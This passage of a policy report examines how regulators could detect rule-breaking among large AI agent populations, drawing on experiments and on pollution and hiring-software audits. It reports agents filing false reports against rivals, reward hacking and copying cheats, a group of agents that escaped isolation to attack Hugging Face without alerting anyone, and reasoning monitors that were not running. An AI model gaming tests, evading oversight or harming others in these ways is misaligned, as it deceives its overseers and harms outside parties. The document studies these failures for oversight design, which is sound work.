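| Task each round | Write a post advertising a product | Answer the same question as a random opponent | Choose how many fish to take from a shared lake |
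| Reward | Votes from 64 simulated users | A win if most of five simulated users prefer the answer | Fish caught |
| Source of the norms | Meta's advertising policies | OpenAI's usage policies and terms | A United Nations code for responsible fishing |
| Agents | 16, 32 or 64 | 16, 32 or 64 | 4 to 20 |

Each run lasted up to 15 rounds. All agents received norms, such as a ban on deceptive product claims, in plain language. To report a rival, an agent named it and gave a reason. If the system removed an agent after a report, that agent earned nothing for the rest of the run.

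In the main runs, half the agents were misaligned. Ye and Steinhardt produced some of these by training a model on bad advice and insecure computer code, neither of which relates to advertising or fishing. Earlier research found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave in unrelated tasks. They prompted the others to win at all costs, to win, with a hint about abusing reports, or to use reports as a weapon. A separate language model judged which agents had really violated a norm. A more expensive judge agreed with it on 81% to 89% of agents, and the cheaper judge's errors were mostly missed violations.

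### False reports against rivals

At first, any report removed its target. In the social media and chatbot environments, the agents trained on bad advice and insecure code filed many false reports, and the system removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. Nobody had trained these agents to misuse reporting or suggested it to them. Removing any rival, honest or not, leaves more votes for the remaining agents.

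In the fishing environment, the same kind of agent reported mostly real violations. An agent that takes too many fish reduces everyone's future catch, so even a selfish agent benefits from its removal. Self-interest can therefore produce honest reports when the violation harms the reporter. A purchasing agent might reliably report a seller that overcharges it, but it has no such reason to report a colleague that splits orders.

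Instructions could override this incentive. Agents told to win at all costs filed so many false reports in the fishing environment that most agents were gone within three rounds.

The rate of false reports per agent did not change noticeably with population size. If that holds beyond 64 agents, the number of false reports and the work of checking them will grow in proportion to the population.

### Five ways to handle a report

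Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms:

- **Naive** removes every agent that anyone reports.
- **Checked** passes each report to a verifier, a small language model that compares the accused agent's last three rounds of actions with the norms. It removes the agent only if the verifier finds a clear violation.
- **Backfire** does the same, but removes the reporter if the verifier rejects the report.
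- **RepVote** gives each agent a reputation between 0 and 1, which determines how much its reports count. The verifier examines an accused agent only when the reputations of those reporting it add up to at least two thirds. Its verdict then changes the reporters' reputations.
- **EscRepVote** works like RepVote, but a false report costs more reputation than an accurate one earns, and each further false report costs more than the last.

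Under Checked, there is no penalty for a false report, so the reporter can try again in the next round. If the verifier wrongly upholds 5% of false reports and its errors are independent, an honest agent that is falsely reported once per round has about an even chance of being removed within 14 rounds.

EscRepVote calculates reputation as

(α + v) / (α + β + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f)),

where v is the number of reports the verifier has upheld and f the number it has rejected. The starting values are α = 2 and β = 1, and the penalty factor k is 3. RepVote uses the same formula with f in place of the whole last term. For an agent that has made no accurate reports, the two formulas give:

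| False reports | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

A new agent can trigger a check on its own, because its reputation of two thirds equals the threshold. After one false report under EscRepVote, it needs the support of another agent with a reputation of at least a third. It has to make six accurate reports to regain its original reputation, compared with 18 after two false reports and 330 after ten.

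RepVote is easier to exploit than EscRepVote because it always lets two accurate reports make up for one false one. An agent that files 300 reports without ever falling below its original reputation can include 100 false ones under RepVote, but only nine under EscRepVote.

The rising penalty also affects honest agents that make mistakes. If the verifier rejects one in 20 of an honest agent's reports, the agent's reputation falls permanently below two thirds after the seventh rejection, at around its 140th report. Runs of 15 rounds are too short to reveal this problem. A permanent system would have to let old mistakes expire. It would also need stable identities, because otherwise an agent could return under a new name and reset its reputation to 0.67.

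### Accuracy and cost

Ye and Steinhardt tested every mechanism in 12 settings, combining the three environments with the four kinds of bad agent. Their score compares the share of violators that a mechanism removes with the share of compliant agents it removes. Removing agents at random would score 1, and higher scores are better. The table gives the scores for bad agents produced by training, followed by results across all 12 settings.

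| Mechanism | Social media | Chatbots | Fishing | Lowest score of 12 | Times best | Verifier cost compared with Checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 | 0 | None |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 | 2 | 1 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 | 5 | 0.14 to 1.97 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.64 to 1.85 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 | 4 | 0.63 to 1.71 |

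EscRepVote came first or second in 11 settings and cost less than Checked in eight. Backfire performed best in five of the six settings in which prompts hinted at or required abusing reports, because it removed bad agents that kept filing false ones. But it also removed good agents for honest mistakes, and in one chatbot setting it did worse than chance. Checked performed best in two settings where agents were prompted only to win. RepVote performed best in the fishing setting in which most reports were accurate, perhaps because harsher penalties were unnecessary there.

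A regulator that doesn't know what kind of misbehaviour to expect would therefore do best with EscRepVote. But small differences between the scores mean little. EscRepVote scores 2.76 in the social media setting in the table, but it scored 3.40 in the same setting in a separate series with half as many runs.

The verifier is a weak point in every mechanism that uses one. Ye and Steinhardt did not test agents that try to fool it, for example with posts written to look harmless to a small language model. Someone would have to recheck a sample of its verdicts.

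Voluntary reporting also misses many violations. Ye and Steinhardt suggest requiring each agent to review another agent, chosen at random, every few rounds. The number of reviews would grow in proportion to the number of agents, and the operators would presumably pay for the computing.

### When the whole team profits from silence

Teammates may report each other too little, unlike rivals, which have a reason to report too much. *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) studies agents trained on a shared reward for finished tasks. Any agent that witnesses an unsafe task can stop it by reporting it, but the whole team, including the reporter, then loses the reward. Training on such a reward can teach agents to stay silent without any agreement between them. An auditor can counteract this by checking agents at random and deducting a fine from the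 team's reward for each one that stayed silent.

Suppose four agents witness an unsafe task worth 1 to the team, and each agent that stays silent faces an expected fine of 0.375. If all four stay silent, the team gains 1 but expects to pay 1.5 in fines, for a net of −0.5. If all four report, the net is 0, so the team does best when they all report. But if only one reports, the team loses the task's value and still expects to pay three fines, for a net of −1.125. The deterrence condition therefore holds for the team as a whole but not for a single member.

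Training can get stuck because it improves behaviour in small steps. If all agents stay silent with the same probability p and decide independently, the team's expected reward is

J(p) = Bp^k − Dp,

where B is the total value of the tasks, D is the total expected fine when everyone is silent, and k is the number of witnesses per task. Reporting is better than silence when D is greater than B. Near complete silence, however, the slope of the curve is kB − D, so training pushes the team back towards silence unless D is greater than kB.

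The factor k appears because each witness has a separate chance to stop the task. With four witnesses, lowering p from 100% to 99% reduces the chance that the task is completed by about 4% but reduces the expected fines by only 1%. In the example, B is 1 and D is 1.5:

| Probability of silence | Team's expected reward |
|---|---|
| 100% | −0.50 |
| 90% | −0.69 |
| 72% | −0.81 |
| 50% | −0.69 |
| 0% | 0 |

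A team that starts out silent would have to get through this dip before training began to favour reporting. One solution is to raise the total expected fine above 4.

Another option, which needs less auditing, is to train the four agents separately and concentrate the audits on one of them. If that agent's expected fine is slightly more than 1, it learns to report regardless of what the others do. The task is then never finished, so the other three gain nothing from silence, and even a tiny fine is enough to make them report. As in Kleiman's dynamic concentration, the order in which agents face the threat matters as well as the total.

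The third solution is a "common draw", in which all four agents follow the same random choice, so they all report or all stay silent. Their expected reward is then (B − D)p, which rises steadily as reporting becomes more likely.

### How often silent teams learned to report

Casheekar and Tangirala tested these ideas on small neural networks, with 64 agents and 128 tasks in the main comparison. Each team had already learned to stay silent before the audits began. A run counted as a recovery if the team ended up completing fewer than 1% of unsafe tasks and at least 90% of legitimate ones.

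In the table, "sequenced" audits are placed so that, in theory, groups learn to report one after another. Every arrangement within a series had the same audit budget.

| Series | Arrangement | Audits | Recoveries | Unsafe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | One shared network, independent choices | Sequenced for separate networks | 0 of 48 | 99.99% |
| First | Witnesses of each task in separate networks | Sequenced | 9 of 48 | 51% |
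| First | Groups of the same sizes, members shuffled | Same as above | 0 of 48 | 85% |
| First | One shared network, common draw | Same as above | 48 of 48 | Under 0.01% |
| Second | Witnesses in separate networks | Sequenced | 22 of 192 | 57% |
| Second | Witnesses in separate networks | Sequenced, second design | 26 of 192 | 58% |
| Second | Witnesses in separate networks | Spread evenly | 0 of 192 | 99.98% |

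Placing audits well helped, since evenly spread audits had almost no effect on the same budget. But even with sequenced audits, nearly nine in ten teams in the second series failed to recover. The theory assumes that training can calculate the exact effect of every small change, but in practice training estimates these effects from samples. At the start, a typical batch of samples had an 82% chance of containing no report of an unsafe task, which left the network with nothing to learn from. On a smaller set of 24 runs, training four times as long raised recoveries with separate networks from 8 to 14. In the first series, an audit budget eight times as large raised recoveries from 9 to 44 of 48.

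The perfect result for the common draw depends on a team's tasks being all safe or all unsafe at any one moment, as they were in the experiments. A team with a mixture of safe and unsafe tasks would stop them all or finish them all.

The auditor also knew which tasks were unsafe and which agents had witnessed them. When the auditor's list named the wrong witnesses for 10% of tasks, the share of unsafe tasks completed rose from 51% to 66%. Casheekar and Tangirala did not test language models, so the percentages may not apply to them. But a regulator shouldn't assume that fines high enough in theory will make agents report. It could test this by planting a few known violations and counting how many the agents report.

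### A message board with 1,200 agents

For days in July 2026, many agents at OpenAI could see one another breaking the rules. The company was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they turned an internal software service into a message board.

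*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and most aimed to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Two staff members of METR, an evaluation organisation, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, conducted the investigation at OpenAI's offices.

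The investigators used an AI model to search about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning, for any attempt to alert a person. They found three to six agents that had considered it and none that had tried. One wrote that it was not its task to report exposed passwords. Others noted that they had no user to notify or no way to report outside, and did not look for one. Some agents posted warnings on the message board, where the agents responsible could read them.

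Many agents had recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to join. Agents also enforced some limits on one another. When one asked permission to email the owner of a private data set, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first dropped it.

The size of the group did not help. If each of 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of alerting a person, the chance that none would do so would have been about six in a million. Either each agent's chance was far lower or the agents' decisions were strongly linked. About 95% of them ran on the same model, so a regulator should not count them as 1,200 independent witnesses.

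This evidence has two weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Sol, which searched the transcripts, was also the model behind about 5% of the agents, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had made mistakes or misled them. The agents were also an unusual group. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. Most agents that behaved well never saw what they might have reported.

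Casheekar and Tangirala note that these agents had separate tasks and no team reward for keeping quiet. A shared reward would have given them another reason to stay silent.

### Reports that nobody acts on

A report from an agent might not have stopped the attack either, because people at OpenAI had already missed several warnings. OpenAI acknowledges that an internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant that discovery was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool also raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board and decided the evaluation could continue.

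OpenAI had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but it was not running them on these evaluations. The company estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

In a Google DeepMind experiment, 100 agents worked on proofs of mathematical conjectures, and one discovered how to make the automatic checker accept fake proofs. tbreak, a technology site, reports that about 24% of the agents acted as whistleblowers, for example by warning others, filing complaints or proposing stronger checks. But according to Casheekar and Tangirala, nobody monitored the complaints during the run, and the agents had no tool for removing a fake proof. In one run, the group passed off its last 34 problems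 as solved in 27 minutes.

Agents may report violations without payment, but someone with the authority to act has to read their reports. In a large population, people could not read every report, just as they could not read every alarm from a monitor. The regulator would have to filter the reports first, perhaps with a verifier and reputations like those in EscRepVote.

### Cheating that spreads

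The fake proofs multiplied because the system automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where agents looking for good techniques found fraudulent ones, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. An agent that witnesses a violation can therefore learn from it instead of reporting it.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured this effect in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents solved programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so a correct program always failed it. The instructions prohibited getting around the tests and required agents to report any task that could not be completed. Cheating included writing a program that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass it.

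When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, agents could read their teammates' submissions and see whether the automatic check had accepted them. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the team's record also cheated. In another, copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and the cheater had been penalised. Reading about a penalty often did not deter agents, just as being sanctioned did not stop the agent Anchor from committing more crimes.

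Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the round after the planted agent first cheated to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Copying may not explain all of this, because in a separate experiment 14% of agents cheated after seeing six teammates, all honest, fail the faulty test.

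Warnings from honest agents worked best early. In the networks, they held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings. In teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the record didn't show whether the cheat had been accepted, but 82% cheated if the record showed that it had been accepted.

Most of these results come from one small OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and all the tasks were programming problems. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. However, Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking of models may depend on the task. Cheating also did not always persist, since no agent in the networks cheated on a second problem.

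### Sampling when violations spread

If violations spread between agents, the result of a random audit goes out of date quickly. Suppose cheating in a large population grows as it did in Vaid's networks. A regulator that audits 400 agents in the first round would estimate the violation rate at 11%, give or take three percentage points. Three rounds later, the true rate would be 30%. If the regulator instead audited 100 agents in each of the four rounds, each estimate would have a margin of six to nine points, but together they would show the rise.

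Missing a few violators is also more serious when violations spread. If one agent in 1,000 breaks a norm, 400 random audits have a 67% chance of finding no violation. The violation rate stays at 0.1% if violations don't spread, but if it grows by 40% per round, roughly the pace in Vaid's networks, it passes 10% after 14 rounds.

Contagion also makes tests of a software version less reliable. An inspector who tested Vaid's agents one at a time would have measured a 7% violation rate for a model that cheated 94% of the time after seeing an accepted cheat. Tests therefore have to show the model the work by other agents that it will encounter in use, including some violations.

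Teammates copy one another, so an auditor who checks whole teams to save effort learns less from each audit, just as an inspector would when checking many cars that run the same software version. Choosing agents at random from the whole population avoids this problem.

The links between agents are useful for finding violators, however. Once an audit uncovers a cheat, the auditor can check the agents that saw it, much as health officials trace an infected person's contacts. In Vaid's networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of other agents. To trace cases this way, the regulator needs a record of which agents read which work. It also needs a separate set of random audits to estimate the overall violation rate, because including the traced cases would inflate the estimate.

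The auditor also has to deal with the cheat itself, because other agents can keep copying it after its author is fined or disconnected. Vaid suggests accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, so that fewer cheats get an "accepted" label. Deleting a rejected cheat from the shared record might protect agents that have not yet seen it, but Vaid did not test this.

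## Third-party audits of factories in Gujarat and hiring software in New York

Agents that witness violations often stay silent or copy them, so a regulator may prefer to rely on professional auditors. But companies usually hire and pay their own auditors. An auditor that reports a violation risks losing the client, and one with a reputation for leniency attracts more clients. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that they knew of no audit market that worked differently. Researchers have studied the results of this arrangement in audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat and of hiring software in New York City.

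### How factory audits worked in Gujarat

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 industrial plants. To make up for weak inspections, the state's High Court in 1996 required the plants likely to pollute most to submit a yearly audit. Auditors visit a plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and send a report to the plant and the board.

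The system had strong formal safeguards. Each audit team needed four members with relevant degrees and had to renew its certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The board could decertify auditors for inaccurate reports and close plants that submitted no report.

Many auditors probably weren't doing the work, since plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. The board considered the reports too unreliable to use and barely reviewed them. Companies went to court to have the audits abolished because the board didn't follow up on them, but they lost.

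### Four changes

Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to test a different system on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010, they put 233 randomly chosen plants under the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system changed four things:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so plants could not shop for a lenient one.
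- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. This covered the cost of a typical audit and left a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. These colleges were not allowed to audit plants of this kind themselves, so they were not competing with the auditors they checked.
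- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers raised the money for the central fund themselves. A permanent scheme would have to collect it from the plants or from taxpayers.

### Readings just below the limit

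Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that they might. The limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93% of these plants were within the limit, but the back-checks found 59% above it.

Most of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to attract attention. The back-checks didn't show this cluster. They would have if plants had been saving money by cleaning their emissions just enough to comply. The back-checks also showed more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, perhaps because it was cheaper to invent a reading just below the limit than to measure a very low one.

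| | Old system: auditors | Old system: back-checks | New system: auditors | New system: back-checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, all pollutants | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |
| Particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system overstated the share of readings within the limit by about 29 percentage points. The new system cut this to about five points. Hiring better auditors does not explain the improvement, because the 15 audit firms, out of 34, that worked under both systems at once in the second year reported more violations under the new one.

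### Cleaner plants, but few more within the limit

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants again. On average, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, where a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. Part of the effect comes from a few plants under the old system with extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

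The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants had cut their pollution, but most were still over the limit, and the other plants had hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the board's penalties. When its own inspectors found a plant at less than 1.5 times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the electricity in under 10% of cases. For plants at more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%. Honest audits therefore made violations more likely to be discovered at every plant, but only the worst polluters faced a high risk of these penalties.

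The researchers tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant, including the equipment plants installed, and that the cleaner air and water were worth about $7,300. They also warn that the effects might fade in the long run, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

### Which change mattered

Every plant under the new system got the whole package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. With only 473 plants, separate tests of each part would have been too imprecise.

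The parts of the reform also depended on one another. If the board had only raised the fee, auditors could have kept the extra money, or passed it back to the plants, without measuring anything. If it had only added back-checks, auditors would still have needed to please plants to be hired again. Random assignment would have achieved little if the fee had stayed too low to pay for the measurements.

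The bonuses started a year after the other changes, which provides some evidence of their separate effect. Under the new system, the pollution that auditors reported fell during the first year, then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. There was no such rise under the old system. The bonuses probably made the reports more accurate, but they weren't the only change. The researchers also used the first year's readings to show auditors how accuracy would be scored, which may have made some of them more careful, and the mix of audit firms had changed.

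The evidence on back-checks alone is weaker. At plants under the old system, auditors reported more accurately soon after a back-check, presumably because they realised another could follow.

### How many back-checks a regulator needs

Back-checking 20% of reports would be expensive for a million agents, but a lower rate may be enough for auditors with more clients. If an auditor with 15 clients falsifies every report and each report has a 20% chance of a back-check, the auditor has a 3.5% chance (0.8^15) of escaping detection. An auditor with 300 clients that does the same has about a 5% chance of escaping at a back-check rate of 1%. In both cases the regulator makes three back-checks per auditor on average, so its work grows with the number of auditors, not the number of agents.

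The same rates also deter an auditor from falsifying a single report as a favour to one client, provided it loses its licence if caught. The small auditor has a 20% chance of losing 15 clients and the large one has a 1% chance of losing 300, so each has an expected loss of three clients. But this works only if the regulator would close an auditor with hundreds of clients over one false report. The regulator would also have to distinguish lies from honest mistakes, and it might hesitate if no other auditor could take over the work.

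### More government inspections

The board could instead have sent its own inspectors more often. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) tested this in a second experiment with the board, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. The experiment covered 960 plants, according to a summary of the same name by the research centre J-PAL. The researchers doubled the inspection rate for some of the plants and required the board to assign the extra inspections at random.

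These plants improved their compliance only slightly. An earlier version of *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* reports that they were more than twice as likely as other plants to be inspected and cited for a violation. However, the board was no more likely to find plants at five times the limit or worse, or to impose costly penalties. In the deterrence condition, doubling the audit probability only doubles the expected fine, so a very small expected fine remains small.

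When the board chose where to send its inspectors, it concentrated on the plants it expected to pollute the most. Duflo and colleagues found that these plants could receive ten inspections a year, while half of all plants received fewer than one. In simulations based on the experiment, inspections that the board targeted reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the board had poor information about how much each plant polluted.

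Random selection works well for back-checks because auditors must not be able to predict which reports will be checked, but it is a poor way to assign inspectors when only a few violators face serious penalties. A regulator of agents that doubled its inspections without knowing where to look might also gain little. It could use reliable third-party audits to decide which operators to inspect, so audits may be more useful for guiding direct enforcement than for replacing it.

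### Bias audits in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to software that scores or screens job applicants and employees seeking promotion. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, employers may use such software only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, and they must publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The department began enforcing the law in July 2023.

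The employer usually rents the tool from a software company, but it is the employer who commissions the audit, because the city has authority over local employers but not over software companies based elsewhere. According to *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), the auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool and must have no financial interest in the companies that do. But the employer still chooses and pays the auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's old system.

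For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts and found wide disagreement about who counts as a legitimate auditor. Auditors also struggled to obtain data from employers and software companies, whereas auditors in Gujarat could take their own measurements at factory chimneys.

The audit's main result is the impact ratio, which compares how often different groups succeed. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women who apply for a job. Their selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. For tools that only give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Auditors calculate the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

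American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 doesn't require any particular ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 can comply with the law by publishing that number, although the employer may be breaking other discrimination laws. The city hoped that publicity would push employers towards fairer tools.

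The ratio can also be misleading when applicants do not state their sex or race. Suppose another 40 people apply for the same job without stating their sex, and ten of them advance. If all 40 are women, the selection rate for women is 50 out of 140, or 36%, and the true ratio is 0.71. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed 116 bias audits and found that most reported no ratios below 0.8, but that many of the tools' ratios could fall below 0.8 once the missing data were counted.

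### Employers decide whether the law applies

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the department's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different obligations. An employer that gives the software's score 40% of the weight and an interview 30% has to commission an audit, but one that reverses these weights does not. Outsiders can't see the weights. Groves and colleagues report that industry lobbying narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt.

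For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites and job listings of 391 employers in late 2023, as if they were applying for jobs. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York, only 14 had published an audit.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, might consider its tool exempt, might still be looking for an auditor, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because outsiders cannot tell which explanation is true. They wrote to employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it is less informative about other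 kinds of work.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. According to Wright and colleagues, auditors interviewed for the companion study by Groves and colleagues believed that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients that paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. An employer's lawyers might well recommend withholding a bad result. The city can fine an employer $500 to $1,500 a day per violation, or up to $547,500 a year, but a published ratio of 0.6 could help applicants win a much more expensive discrimination case.

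New York's published ratios thus look suspiciously good, much like the readings in Gujarat. Back-checks in Gujarat showed that auditors were reporting false numbers. New York's published numbers could all be accurate and still give a misleading overall picture, because employers can choose not to publish bad results. Back-checks of published audits would not reveal these omissions. The city would need to know which employers had commissioned an audit, for example by requiring auditors to send it every report directly.

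The law seems to have changed some behaviour. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York.

### Waiting for complaints

The department relies mainly on complaints to find violations. Applicants rarely know that software ranked them, let alone how much weight the employer gave the result, so they have little to base a complaint on.

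In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

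The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and how companies published the results. The department had not used its workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office, though it could have done both.

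This second review served as a back-check on the regulator, and it shows that officials can read audit reports without noticing what is wrong. But it missed the main problem, which was companies that had published no audits. The 32 companies it covered came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to handle complaints better, consult technical experts and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found, or to set up a process for finding violations without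 complaints. Without such a process, the department can't know how widespread non-compliance is.

Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the department no power to start investigations itself. Timko and Schmidt, whose consultancy advises employers on these audits, report that the Comptroller considers such investigations lawful.

DLA Piper expects stricter enforcement. The New York City Council passed *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), which orders research into how algorithmic tools affect employees. The research could help the city learn which tools employers use, but the law doesn't oblige anyone to publish an audit. Cunningham and Witt (2026), two employment lawyers, point to a different approach in Illinois. The Illinois norm concerns the outcome rather than the paperwork that New York regulates. Since January, the state has banned the discriminatory use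 of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use it.

### Applying the two cases to agents

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the auditor | The plant | A central fund | The employer |
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Researchers, at random | The employer |
| Who repeats the auditor's measurements | Nobody, as a rule | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings | Nobody, as a rule |
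| Who knows what the rule covers | The board, roughly | The board, roughly | Each employer |

A regulator of agents could copy most of the new system from Gujarat. It could charge operators a fee for each agent, use the fees to pay auditors, and assign auditors to operators at random. Laws that license private AI verifiers also have to settle who pays the verifiers and who assigns them. If auditors need months to understand an operator's software, the regulator could assign them to the same operator for several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for complex businesses.

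Back-checks would be harder to apply to agents, because an operator may update them between the audit and the back-check. A chimney that was dirty during an audit will usually still be dirty ten days later. The operator would have to keep the audited version, with its instructions, tools and records, so that a second auditor could repeat the tests. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether a different result came from a dishonest auditor or a new release. The second auditor should also be free to choose new test cases and to examine agents in live use without warning, since an operator could tighten its agents' spending limits for the day of an announced audit.

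The greatest difficulty is finding out which agents exist. Hiring tools and purchasing agents have no visible sign, like a factory's chimney, to help an inspector find them. Even for factories, the board in Gujarat had no definitive list of the plants that needed an audit. The researchers started with 633 plants that appeared to qualify, but 160 of them turned out not to. In each of the two years, about 30% of the plants under the new system submitted no audit, some because they disputed that they had to.

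Wright and colleagues recommend that the law cover every tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. A similar rule for agents could cover every program that can spend money without a person's approval. An operator could not avoid the rule by calling its agent an assistant. A regulator could look for unregistered agents by comparing the register with banks' payment records.

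## Licensed private verifiers for AI

The pollution auditors in Gujarat knew what to measure because the state had set limits for pollutants. Few such limits exist for AI, and Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, doubt that governments can write them quickly enough. They propose that governments choose the results, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private companies to work out how to achieve them. Several American states have passed laws based on parts of this idea.

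### Regulatory markets

The system has three parties: the government, the companies that build or use AI, and the private regulators that supervise those companies. For driverless cars, one of the examples in *Regulatory Markets*, it would work like this:

1. The government sets a target for accidents.
2. Organisations that want to become private regulators apply for a licence and show that their methods can meet the target.
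3. Every operator of driverless cars has to hire a licensed regulator. It can choose among them and switch later.
4. The private regulator sets the detailed rules. It might require access to the cars' data, for instance, and use machine learning to look for risky driving. With the government's authorisation, it can also fine its clients.
5. The government compares accident rates among the different regulators' clients and can suspend or revoke a licence if the results are poor.

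*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an earlier version of the proposal, already had private regulators compete on price but not on quality. Since each regulator has to meet the government's target to keep its licence, a client that switches to a cheaper one should get a more efficient regulator, not a more lenient one. For this to work, the government must be able to do without a bad regulator. Hadfield and Clark therefore want several regulators in each field, possibly with a cap on each one's market share.

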